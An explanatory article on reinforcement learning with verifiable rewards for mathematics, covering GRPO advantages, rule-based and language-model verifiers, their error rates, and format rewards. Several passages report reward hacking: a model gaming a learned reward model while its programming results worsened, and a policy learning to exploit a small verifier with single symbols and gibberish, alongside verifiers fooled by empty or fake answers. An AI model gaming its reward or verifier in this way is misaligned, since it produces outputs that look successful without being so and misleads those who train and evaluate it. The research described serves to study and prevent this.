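# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematical reasoning: accuracy rewards, format rewards and response length

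## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what happens in one training step?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using rewards set by a program that checks the model's output, with no human rating. In mathematics, the process is roughly that the model writes several solutions to a problem, the program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and the training algorithm makes the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely. Researchers also use RLVR for programming, where tests check the output, and for instructions that a script can verify. Mathematics suits the method well because an exam problem usually has one short answer, and comparing two answers takes very little computation.

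A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A model's *chain of thought* is the working it writes out before its answer. A *reasoning model* has had further training that makes it write a long chain of thought, often with checks and changes of approach. The *response* is everything the model writes for one problem, including the working and the answer, and its length is the number of tokens in it.

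RLVR needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because there is nothing to reinforce until the model reaches a right answer by itself. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) compares the training to learning a video game, since nobody shows the model a complete solution.

### Where the method came from

Before RLVR, the last stage of training was usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

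*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most later work builds on. The paper used a learned reward model, not verifiable rewards in the present sense, to score the 64 responses sampled for each question. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

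The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI. The Tülu team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They presented this as a simplification of existing methods and credited earlier work that had done much the same for mathematics alone. About half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. They also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward, but the verified reward alone worked better.

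What made the method famous was *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from January 2025, and in particular the model R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates written solutions, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what it could discover. Two rules set the reward, and they carried equal weight:

- The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not.
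- The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning between a designated pair of tags.

The prompt specified this layout but contained no advice on solving the problems. The 26,000 mathematics questions in DeepSeek's training data included no proofs, because a program cannot easily check a proof.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding a learned reward model on reasoning tasks. First, in large-scale training, the language model finds outputs that the reward model scores highly although they are no better, which is called reward hacking. Second, retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. The paper gives an example of reward hacking from a different training run, which used a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept climbing while the model's results on competitive programming problems got worse. With the rule-based rewards, R1-Zero went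 from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

GRPO has stayed in use since, with modifications. The best-known variant is *DAPO* (2025), which ByteDance and Tsinghua University released with its code and data. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO and its relatives as the basis of most modern RLVR systems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) still uses GRPO and DAPO as its baselines.

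### One training step

A step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, called a *group*, for a total of 512. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the responses in a group differ, and with luck some are right and some are wrong.

Next, the *verifier* scores every response. In the simplest case, each response gets 1 or 0. R1-Zero adds a format reward to its accuracy reward, so the total can take more than two values. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two scores instead, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets 0 and the reward stays at 1 or 0. The arithmetic below assumes a reward with two values.

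The algorithm then turns rewards into *advantages*. An advantage expresses how much better a response did than expected, and GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose k of the N responses in a group are correct. The mean reward is k/N and the standard deviation works out at √(k(N − k))/N. Putting these into the formula gives two possible values:

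- for a correct response, A = +√((N − k)/k)
- for a wrong response, A = −√(k/(N − k))

In a group of eight responses with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct responses total about +3.46 and the six wrong ones about −3.46, a balance that *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves in general. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, a variant that appears in *SPPO* (2026), which moves the values slightly closer to zero, to +1.62 and −0.54.

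| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

Training therefore pushes strongly toward a rare success on a hard problem and strongly away from a rare failure on an easy one. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, so the rewards in *DAPO*, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

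The last part of the step is the update. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the problems in the batch:

J = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ] − β·KLᵢₜ }

Here oᵢ is the i-th response and |oᵢ| is its length. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives to token t divided by the token's probability when it was generated. Every ratio is 1 at the start of the update. J grows when tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The clip limits this growth. With ε at the common value of 0.2, raising the probability of a positive-advantage token from 0.01 increases J only until the probability reaches 0.012. The factor 1/|oᵢ| averages over the tokens of a response, and researchers disagree about whether it favours long or short responses.

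GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, each token in a correct response gets +1.73, including those in any false start that the model later abandoned. A wrong response gets −0.58 on every token, even if nine of its ten steps are sound. GRPO cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single response, so it relies on good steps appearing more often in correct responses over many groups.

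Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the update is a direction times a multiplier. The direction is the average gradient of the correct responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, where a response's gradient is the change in parameters that would make it more likely. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation, shown in the last column of the table. The result applies to the first update after sampling and leaves out the clip, the KL term and the averaging over length. Within those limits, an evenly split group moves the model most because its standard deviation is highest.

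### PPO, the KL term and the token limit

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that the Tülu team used. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from the part of the response written so far. The advantage of a token then depends on how later rewards and predictions compare with the prediction at that point. The second network takes a lot of memory. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the final reward is also hard to predict for long chains of thought, where the model may later contradict what it wrote at the beginning.

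PPO's performance depends on λ, a setting that controls how far the final reward carries back to earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95 but nearly matched it at 1.0. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1 because, at 1, errors in the predictions accumulate over a long response. Their experiments used a handful of problems and a different model, so the two findings are hard to compare directly.

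The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model before RLVR. The coefficient β sets the term's weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which lets the model move even further from its starting point. *DAPO* drops the term, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. In PPO, the KL penalty is usually part of the reward at each token and adds up over the response, so it may also discourage length.

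The token limit is the maximum response length in training. A response that hits the limit is cut off, usually before the final answer, and so gets no reward. *Tulu 3* gave such responses a penalty of −10. Limits have grown from 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* to 20,480 in *DAPO*. The limit for R1-Zero was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 after step 8,200.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The advantage formula then divides zero by zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage is 0. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent and explain that it offers either no success to imitate or no failure to move away from. Only the KL term still acts on it, and Fatemi and colleagues found that this term alone can change a model's behaviour when nothing opposes it.

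Silent groups are common. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, a group of N is silent with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at a success rate of either 95% or 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with public success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 16 reduce this to 32% and groups of 64 to 17%, but they require correspondingly more samples. The share of all-correct groups also tends to rise during training, because the model learns to solve more of the problems reliably.

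A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong gives no training signal but takes as much compute to generate as a useful one, so training pipelines try to remove such groups. Many do so in advance. *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering out easy problems before training and gradually moving to harder ones as common practice. Others remove these groups during training. *DAPO* samples more problems than it needs and discards the groups that are all correct or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. ByteDance added DAPO's techniques one at a time, and this one, added last, brought the largest single gain, raising the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

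The filtering also has drawbacks. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, filling every batch with mixed groups required 3.5 times as much sampling. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size also leads to discarding hard problems the model could occasionally solve, because no correct answer happened to appear in that group, and that training narrows to problems of medium difficulty. Bounhar and colleagues worry that removing easy problems, which have short solutions, leaves a training set made up mostly of problems with long ones.

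### Benchmarks and metrics

Most of the evidence on RLVR consists of scores on two tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students in the United States. One year's set has 30 problems, each with an integer answer, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and a gap of two or three points between training runs may not mean much. MATH-500 consists of 500 problems held out from the MATH collection. It is easier and its scores vary less, but R1-Zero already scored 95.9% on it, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

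The usual metric is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. One attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators average over several. DeepSeek used 64 responses per problem for AIME and 16 for MATH. Another metric, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct. The two metrics can move in opposite directions. Plyusov and colleagues found that GRPO with groups of eight had a better pass@1 on the 2025 AIME than GRPO with groups of two, but a worse pass@256. Some papers also report the accuracy of a majority vote over many responses. This tends to be higher than pass@1 (86.7% against 77.9% for R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME), so the two figures are not comparable.

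Most public experiments train open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their scores are useful for comparing training runs but are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

R1-Zero's accuracy reward depends on the final answer and its format reward on a pair of tags, so neither depends directly on length. Yet R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, while Bounhar and colleagues, who also used no length penalty, trained a model whose solutions became about half as long as before. Longer or shorter working may raise the chance of a correct answer, in which case the reward encourages it indirectly. Some other part of the training may also affect length regardless of accuracy, and the obvious candidates are the averaging in the loss, the token limit and the choice of problems.

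## How does a program decide whether a mathematical answer is correct?

To set the accuracy reward, the verifier extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences in notation that have no mathematical meaning, and tests whether the result equals the reference answer. An error at any step can cause the verifier to reject a correct answer (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*).

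### Extracting and comparing

The prompt usually tells the model to put its answer between answer tags or inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The program then extracts whatever it finds there. Some programs are less strict. The one in *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last integer, fraction or boxed expression in the response. This finds an answer even when the model omits the box, but it can pick up the wrong number if the model adds a remark after its answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a score on MATH by up to 10 points.

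The simplest comparison requires the two answers to have identical characters. A looser one converts both to decimals and allows a small difference. The most general one treats both as algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. Answers with variables need this kind of check, since (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal but have different characters and no single decimal value. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can perform it, and Math-Verify, a widely used checker from Hugging Face, reads LaTeX and tests for equivalence.

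Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. The table shows the verdicts under each rule. Normalising here means removing spaces and final full stops and writing `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2. The last two checks run on the normalised text.

| Answer in the response | Identical characters | Identical after normalising | Equal within 0.01% | Symbolically equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | accept | accept | accept | accept |
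| `1/2.` | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| `2/4` | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| `0.5` | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| `0.49999` | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| `one half` | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The only false positive comes from the numerical check, which accepts 0.49999. Judging the last row correctly requires either a list of number words or a verifier that understands language.

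Real checkers are less predictable than these rules, mainly because they have to parse the text first. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways. Most of the rewrites kept the mathematical meaning and some deliberately changed it, so the right verdict was known without human judges. Xin tested four checkers, scoring each only on the kinds of notation it is meant to handle. A string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work accepted 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. A cascade that tries exact text, then a numerical comparison and then SymPy accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on about half of the pairs.

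Some of the failures involved the forms in the table. The string normaliser rejected 25% of the rewrites that converted between fractions and decimals. The cascade crashed on every unreduced fraction, whereas default Math-Verify accepted all of them. At the default setting, 93% of Math-Verify's failures involved only whitespace and punctuation, partly because about half of the rewrites in the test were of this type. Xin also cautions that models don't produce the variants equally often. In a boxed answer, for instance, the full stop usually falls outside the box, so extraction removes it.

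The cascade also produced false positives for large numbers because its numerical check allows a difference of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. The other three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one.

### Why training sets favour integer answers

An integer can be written in very few ways, so even a crude comparison nearly always judges it correctly. Other kinds of answer are harder to check. In Xin's audit, default Math-Verify rejected 37.5% of the equivalent rewrites of sets, and the string normaliser rejected 35.1% of those involving square roots. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often leave problems out of training and evaluation because rules struggle to verify them. They describe DeepScaleR, a popular training set, as consisting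 of problems whose answers are plain numbers or simple expressions.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to check but easy to guess, and GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a real solution. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and a group of eight blind guesses has a 90% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as on AIME, the chance for a group of eight falls to 0.8%.

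Proofs have no short answer to compare. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. However, a person or program first has to translate the problem into that language, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the check does not establish whether the translation matches the original problem.

Training on problems chosen for easy verification may leave a model weaker on problems whose answers are hard to verify. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 hard-to-verify problems and used language models to grade the answers. The same 7-billion-parameter base model scored 53.0% after training on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems and 58.6% after training on 5,000 Big-Math problems with answers that are often hard to verify, even though a rule-based checker set the rewards in both cases. The gap may have other causes, since half of the benchmark also comes from Big-Math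 and the two training sets differ in more than their answer formats.

### How often rule-based verifiers are wrong

The most detailed measurements for mathematics come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label each correct or incorrect. On 1,000 responses that two people also labelled, agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

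They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that really are correct, was about 99% or higher for all three checkers on every mathematics set. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
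| VERL (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's main figure, that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average, fits only the string-matching checker. The other two checkers, which parse LaTeX, reject 7–8% of them on the mathematics sets. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference was the equivalent binomial coefficient C(n, 4).

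Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. If they are right, a checker that is adequate at the start of training may become less adequate as the model improves.

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and when they reviewed 200 of these by hand, all but one were correct. The figure looks far worse than Huang and colleagues' because it is a share of the rejected answers rather than of the correct ones. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 problems correctly and the checker has a recall of 90%. The checker then rejects 85 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. In Xu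 and colleagues' data, the 87,000 false negatives were roughly 9% of about a million responses, which is similar to what Huang and colleagues found.

The two audits differ on the main cause of false negatives. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary words in either the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation (for example, an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other). Xin found mostly whitespace and punctuation. Xu and colleagues examined a model's actual responses, so their ranking is probably the better guide to errors in training.

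### What an error does to the advantage

GRPO compares each response with its group, so one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every response in the group. Here is what happens in a group of eight when the verifier misjudges a single response:

| Truly correct responses | Verifier's error | Misjudged response | What it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rejects a correct one | −0.38 | +1.73 |
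| 2 | accepts a wrong one | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 1 | rejects the correct one | 0 | +2.65 |
| 0 | accepts a wrong one | +2.65 | 0 |
| 8 | rejects a correct one | −2.65 | 0 |

A false positive does the most damage on a problem the model can't solve. The group should have produced no update, but now the update pushes strongly toward a wrong answer, with no correct response to counteract it. A false negative does the most damage on a problem the model always solves. Training then pushes away from one correct response, and since its mathematics is as good as that of the others, the main thing the model can learn is to avoid a way of writing the answer. That may be harmless, but Gupta and Joshi describe models that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected English answers.

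On hard problems, false negatives mostly remove training signal. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems and compared the checker's verdicts with those of language models used as judges. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to 50% of the problems, while the judges rejected every response to only 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the checker gave no credit even though at least one response was correct.

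The average effect has a simple formula. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and r the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then has an expected reward of 1 − r and a wrong one has an expected reward of a. The gap between them is

J = 1 − a − r

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this threshold and reproduces it by adding artificial errors to the rewards for programming tasks. The formula is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

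Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. In the programming experiments, the type of error also mattered at the same J. With J at 0.3, a model trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6 and one trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 without errors.

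### How much error can training tolerate?

Training seems to tolerate quite a lot of errors in the rewards if they are random. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the tolerance depends on the model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. At error rates of up to 20%, the model's average score late in training stayed within one point of the run without added errors, though the paper warns that the uncertainty in its results allows for larger losses.

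A checker's errors are rarely random in practice, because a checker that can't read one correct answer to a problem will probably fail on similar answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on responses to the same problem, where 0 would mean independent errors. Some of this correlation may only reflect that certain problems are harder than others. Still, the checker is more likely to reject every correct response in a group when its false negatives are clustered than when they are scattered.

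Wrong reference answers are a more serious case, because the checker can work perfectly and still reward the same wrong answer every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training on wrong references lowered accuracy substantially. Earlier work had suggested that 100% wrong references were nearly as good as correct ones, but at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were right. Either the problem had several valid answers and the original reference listed only one, or the equivalence check had missed a match. Zhu and Kang removed these answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 and 10 points lower on AIME than the model trained on correct references. With 10% wrong references, scores were an average of 1.5 points lower across the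 benchmarks.

These wrong references were answers that the base model had produced, so the model reached them easily. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct references. Responses also became shorter as the share of wrong references rose, by 5% to 24% on average. On AIME, they fell from 1,343 tokens with correct references to 932 with only wrong ones. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a sign of weaker reasoning. Errors in the accuracy reward can therefore shorten responses even without a length penalty.

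The evidence suggests that errors by ordinary rule-based checkers cause a moderate loss. Nearly all of these errors are false negatives, and correcting them during training has raised scores by two or three points on average.

### Language models as verifiers

The usual fix is to add a language model as a second checker. In the hybrid design that Huang and colleagues tested, the rule-based checker first evaluates every response, and the language model rechecks only the rejected ones. This keeps the rule-based checker's reliable acceptances and limits the extra computation. With various small language models as the second checker, recall rose by about three points and precision mostly stayed above 98%, although it was lower on Skywork-OR1.

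Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% over six mathematics benchmarks before it was trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR. Training with Math-Verify alone raised the average to 55.0%. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a second verifier raised it to 57.3%, but training took about 26% longer. The gap between the two setups remained with more training.

TinyV uses the same arrangement, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained to recognise false negatives. It adds only 6% to the training time because it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The average score rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one base model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Much of this improvement comes from the hard-to-verify benchmark, where the gains were 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues graded those three with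 the rule-based checker, which may have marked correct answers in unusual forms as wrong, so these figures could understate the improvement.

The text of a submission can mislead a language model into accepting it, even when it contains no answer. For 471 problems, Huang and colleagues submitted 13 types of non-answer, including gibberish and "empty symbols" such as a single opening brace. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted the empty symbols 44.4% of the time, and the small reasoning model from the successful training run accepted them 23.6% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted them 18.9% of the time. Fake explanations submitted in place of answers fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9% of the time.

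Gupta and Joshi describe similar results from another study, in which a verifier approved a response that was only a colon. The false-positive rate, averaged over single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:", was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols. The prompt may explain the difference, because a version that Huang and colleagues print includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. If so, the prompt's wording matters at least as much as the model's size.

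A verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses does not predict whether a model will learn to exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small reasoning model on verification examples. It then recognised 62% of the correct responses that Math-Verify had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. But it was a worse source of rewards, with a best average of 55.6%, because after about 450 training steps the model being trained learned to exploit it with single symbols and gibberish.

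xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict directly, was much harder to fool. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.2% of empty symbols, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that first writes out its reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to steer it. They recommend rules wherever those have both high precision and high recall, and otherwise a hybrid with a direct-verdict model.

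### Right answers from wrong working

Even a perfect comparison of answers doesn't check the reasoning. Han and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many three-digit positive integers have an odd number of even digits. A number qualifies if it has one even digit or three. The first digit can't be 0, so it has four even choices (2, 4, 6 and 8) and five odd ones. Each of the other two digits has five even choices and five odd ones.

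The model being trained mixed up the four and the five:

| Case | Correct count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hundreds digit is even | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |
| Only the tens digit is even | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 |
| Only the units digit is even | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 |
| **Exactly one even digit** | **350** | **325** |
| All three digits are even | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |
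| **Total** | **450** | **450** |

The first subtotal is 25 too low and the count for three even digits is 25 too high, so the errors cancel. The model then checked its result by counting the numbers with zero or two even digits. It made the same kind of mistake, got 500 instead of 450, and subtracted this from the 900 three-digit numbers to get 400. It gave 450 as its final answer despite the contradiction.

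A verifier that compares answers accepts this response, so GRPO normally reinforces all of it, including the false counts and the decision to ignore a failed check. If the response had ended with the check, it would have failed under the extraction rule that takes the last number.

Han and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter language model to find the first mistake in the solution, and it correctly identified the first count of 125. They also tested three language models as judges on 100 solutions, half of which the automatic verifier had accepted. When given a correct reference solution, each judge's verdicts matched the verifier's on 91 to 93 of the 100. They suggest that some of the mismatches are flawed solutions with correct answers, but they don't count them.

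## What does a format reward add, and how much of the gain is only learning the format?

A format reward depends only on the layout of a response. The program that assigns it checks for tags around the reasoning, tags around the answer, a box around the final result, or some combination of these. A completely wrong solution can therefore earn the full format reward.

R1-Zero's format reward required only the reasoning tags, and Fatemi and colleagues required only the box. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed check for models that answer questions about images. A response gets a format score of 0 unless it has reasoning tags with some text between them, followed by answer tags. If the answer is a short item such as a number or letter, the answer part must also contain exactly one box, and a missing or extra box halves the format score.

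### Combining format with accuracy

The simplest way to combine accuracy and format rewards is a weighted sum. R1-Zero weighted the two equally, while Vero weights accuracy at 0.8 and format at 0.2 (and subtracts a penalty when a response comes close to the token limit). Another option is a gate, which gives no reward unless the format is right. Fatemi and colleagues used a gate for GRPO, where a response got 1 if its answer was correct and boxed, and 0 otherwise.

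For PPO, they instead gave +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no box. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder penalty, with one of its verifiers returning 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 if it can't extract an answer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher one, giving −1 to any response that breaks the format.

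The table compares these schemes, with the equal-weight sum scaled to a maximum of 1. The values for the two sums apply if the verifier can still find a correct answer when the layout is wrong.

| Scheme | Correct, right layout | Correct, wrong layout | Wrong, right layout | Wrong, wrong layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights (R1-Zero) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum, 0.8 and 0.2 (Vero) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
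| Gate (Fatemi and colleagues, GRPO) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded (Fatemi and colleagues, PPO) | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Strict penalty (Zeng and colleagues) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The schemes differ most in how they score a correct answer in the wrong layout. Vero's sum gives it most of the reward, while the last two schemes give it less than a wrong answer in the right layout.

### Why a small weight can push as hard as a large one

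Under GRPO, a format reward weight of 0.2 often fails to keep format secondary to accuracy, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take a group of eight responses to a problem that the model can't solve. All eight answers are wrong, but six responses follow the layout and two don't. If the format reward is w, six responses earn w and two earn 0. The mean is 0.75w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so the advantages are:

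- right layout: (w − 0.75w) / 0.433w = +0.58
- wrong layout: (0 − 0.75w) / 0.433w = −1.73

The w cancels, so a format reward of 0.1 produces an update exactly as strong as a format reward of 1.0. Both updates are as strong as the one an accuracy reward would produce if six of the eight answers were correct. The same happens when all eight answers are correct and only their format differs.

With an accuracy reward alone, or with a gate, this group would provide no training signal. The format reward provides one, but it reflects only layout. GRPO gives an advantage of +0.58 to every token in the six wrong solutions that follow the layout, including the faulty steps. If seven of the eight responses follow the layout, the one that doesn't gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest magnitude possible in a group of eight. Once all eight follow it, the format reward adds the same amount to each and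 no longer has any effect.

The weight does matter when the answers differ. Suppose two of the eight responses are correct and in the right layout, four are wrong but in the right layout, and two are wrong in both respects:

| Response | Gate | Sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right layout (2) | +1.73 | +1.69 | +1.41 |
| Wrong, right layout (4) | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0 |
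| Wrong, wrong layout (2) | −0.58 | −0.91 | −1.41 |

Training with Vero's weights still discourages a wrong answer in the right format, though less than the gate does, while training with equal weights doesn't discourage it at all.

An algorithm that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the format reward's weight in every case. In the all-wrong group, a format reward of 0.1 would then give advantages of +0.025 and −0.075, a tenth of what a reward of 1.0 would give.

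### The case for and against strict formats

The main argument for a format reward is that the verifier has to find the answer before it can check it, so it marks a correct answer in an unexpected place as wrong. This is a practical problem with base models. Sarch and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B-Base, one of the base models they used, followed instructions so poorly that they had another language model extract its answers on three benchmarks. Reasoning tags instead separate the working from the answer, so a person or a program can inspect the working or hide it from the user. A format reward may also affect response length. In an experiment with a subsequence problem, a format bonus kept responses long.

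Zeng and colleagues argue against format rewards. They trained each of ten base models with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, normally with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For two of the models, they also tried giving −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the answer in a box. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer but no more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could already follow the format and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter.

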